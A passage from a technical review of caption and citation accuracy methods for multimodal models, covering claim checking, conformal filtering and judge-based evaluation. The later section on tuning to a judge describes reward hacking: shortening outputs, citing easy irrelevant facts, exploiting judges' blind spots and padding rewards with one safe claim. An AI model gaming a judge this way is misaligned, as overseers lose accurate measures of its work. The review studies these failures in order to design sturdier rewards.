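On a test with 19 queries about news events, the critics raised the average of six MiRAGE measures only slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535, and citation precision fell from 0.875 to 0.854. Instructing the model to write atomic claims then raised the average to 0.673, and adding speech transcripts raised it to 0.739. The critics may be more useful once the claims are atomic, but the paper doesn't test the finished system without them.

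Using a general-purpose Qwen model as the judge instead of the specialised entailment model lowered the finished system's average from 0.739 to 0.704.

### Deleting rejected facts and rewriting

CapMAS, the captioning system described earlier, generates five captions for an image, merges them and splits the result into atomic claims. It then checks each claim and writes a new caption from those that pass.

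Jain and colleagues compared it with a model that writes one caption without any checking. Recall here is the share of questions about the image that a reader can answer from the caption alone.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average length | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caption, no checking | 78.8% | 60.0% | 348 words | 8.7 seconds |
| CapMAS | 84.7% | 60.0% | 190 words | 115.3 seconds |
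| SimLoss FFT | 84.9% | 59.9% | 115 words | 5.8 seconds |

These results suggest that CapMAS removed errors and repetition without losing useful detail. However, the failure rate given earlier for finished CapMAS captions implies a precision of only about 76%. That rate comes from a separate analysis in the same paper, and if both analyses used the same judge and settings, rewriting may not have improved precision.

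SimLoss FFT, Jain and colleagues' own method, achieved similar precision without checking claims. It trains the captioning model to keep enough information in its internal representation to identify the source image among others. When speed matters, this kind of training may be more practical than checking and rewriting every caption.

### Keeping errors below a chosen rate

Conformal filtering deletes claims that score below a threshold, which is chosen using labelled examples to give a statistical guarantee about the errors that remain. An arbitrary threshold gives no such guarantee. Atabuzzaman and colleagues apply conformal filtering to image descriptions in their IntroConformal system. They ask the model that wrote a description whether each claim is true, and score the claim by the model's probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

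They then test many thresholds on 400 descriptions with labelled claims. For each threshold, they delete the claims that score below it and calculate the share of false claims left in each description. If three claims remain and one is false, the error rate is 33%. If no claims remain, it counts as 0%. They average these rates and add a margin for chance:

upper limit = average error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

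Here n is the number of descriptions and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is too low. With n = 400 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.4 percentage points. Suppose the target is 10% and the labelled descriptions give these results:

| Threshold | Average error rate | Upper limit | Meets the 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.0% | 14.4% | No |
| 0.80 | 6.5% | 11.9% | No |
| 0.90 | 4.0% | 9.4% | Yes |
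| 0.95 | 2.0% | 7.4% | Yes |

The method chooses 0.90 because it is the lowest threshold that meets the target and so deletes the fewest claims. Suppose a new description says that a dog is on a sofa (0.97), the sofa is blue (0.92) and the dog is asleep (0.74). The filter keeps the first two claims and deletes the third.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Correcting for up to 20,000 thresholds adds 7.0 points, so Atabuzzaman and colleagues can guarantee an error rate of only 17%, not their target of 10%. The total margin is then 12.4 points, so 400 descriptions are too few to guarantee 10% even if the filtered descriptions contain no errors. Testing only 100 thresholds would reduce the margin to 9.3 points.

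#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies only if new images and prompts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and the model stays the same. A threshold chosen using holiday photographs guarantees nothing about X-rays, and a model update requires a new calibration. The guarantee also covers only the average across descriptions, so an individual description can contain many more errors than average.

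The filter also depends on the labels, which came from GPT models. A person who reviewed 372 claims labelled by GPT-5.4 agreed with 86.0% of the labels. Random label errors made the filter stricter in a test, but labels that consistently accept the same kind of false claim could make it too lenient.

#### What the filter removes

After filtering, descriptions of 100 everyday photographs by LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, had an average error rate of 5.4%, well within the guarantee. But this average counts the 25% of descriptions that lost every claim as having no errors. The other descriptions averaged 7.2%. The filter caught 97.4% of the false claims, but the paper's precision figure implies that about 59% of the claims it removed were true.

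Empty descriptions had a much larger effect on an earlier method that scores claims with CLIP, a model that matches images and text. For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of invoices, that method had an average error rate of 7.3%, but it left 77% of the descriptions empty. Since empty descriptions count as having no errors, the average error rate among the rest was about 32%.

### Tuning a system to its judge

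A developer can train a model to get better verdicts, or keep adjusting a system until its score rises. Either approach can raise the score without making the answers more useful.

#### Saying less and choosing easy facts

A system can avoid errors by making fewer claims. Jain and colleagues tested FeedQuill, which trains a captioning model on a reward that includes a judge's verdicts. After training, the captions shrank from 348 words to 164, but precision rose only from 78.8% to 79.7%, and recall fell slightly. The reward also included two similarity measures, so the judge may not be the only reason the captions became shorter.

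A scoring rule can discourage models from leaving out citations. The grounded accuracy measure in *ASSEMBLE* (2026) gives credit for a question only if the answer is correct and at least half of its valid citations match the annotated evidence. Answers without valid citations get zero and still count towards the average. A model could also pad its answer by repeating evidence it has already cited. The training method in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) rewards valid citations, penalises invalid ones, and uses a separate reward term to discourage repetition.

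Choosing easy facts can also raise a score. Qwen3-VL-Instruct, which had no access to the sound, had the highest grounding score in the comparison on WorldSense (69.4) when it added citations after answering, although only 50.0% of its answers were correct. Wan and colleagues explain that models without audio often describe and cite visible details that don't help answer the question. Nobody had tuned this model to the score, but a model trained to maximise it could learn to do the same. Requiring a correct answer, as the measure in *ASSEMBLE* does, would make this less rewarding.

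#### Exploiting blind spots

Training on verdicts can also teach a model which false claims its judge accepts. Jain and colleagues cite research in which judges accepted about 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Training with such a judge would reward at least three quarters of a model's invented details as if they were true.

Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SER*, tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Their model supports its answers by naming objects in a video and giving a time and a box for each one. A judge scores whether the boxed area supports the correct answer (r) and how well the box fits the object (ℓ). A weight ω lowers the reward if the stated time is far from any frame the judge can check:

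reward = ω × r × ℓ

The scores are multiplied, so a tight box around an irrelevant object gets a low score, as does a huge box that happens to include the right object. On V-STAR, a video benchmark, the trained model scored 49.6 on the combined measure, compared with 46.6 for an earlier system that also cites times and boxes.

A model could still exploit this design. The reward is an average over at most the first three claims, so a response with one safe claim can score as high as a response with three. The judge also sees the model's full response, including its reasoning, and plausible explanations can make judges more willing to accept wrong answers.

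#### Changing the judge

If developers use one judge while building a system, scoring the finished system with a different judge can show whether they tuned it too closely to the first. CRAFT was developed with a Qwen model as the judge, while the official competition used CLUE.

| Measure | Judge used during development | CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the report's facts that the reference supports | 76.0% | 72.4% |
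| Share of reference facts in the report | 81.0% | 36.1% |
| Citation precision | 93.5% | 60.5% |
| Citation recall | 51.2% | 24.2% |

Human raters gave the reports an average of 2.54 out of 5 and cast none of their 57 best-response votes for CRAFT. These results are consistent with a system tuned to its judge, but they could also arise because the sets of queries differed somewhat, because the human scores also covered qualities such as fluency, or because CLUE is a worse judge of these reports. Scoring both the original baseline and the finished system with CLUE on the same queries would show how much of the improvement depends on the judge.
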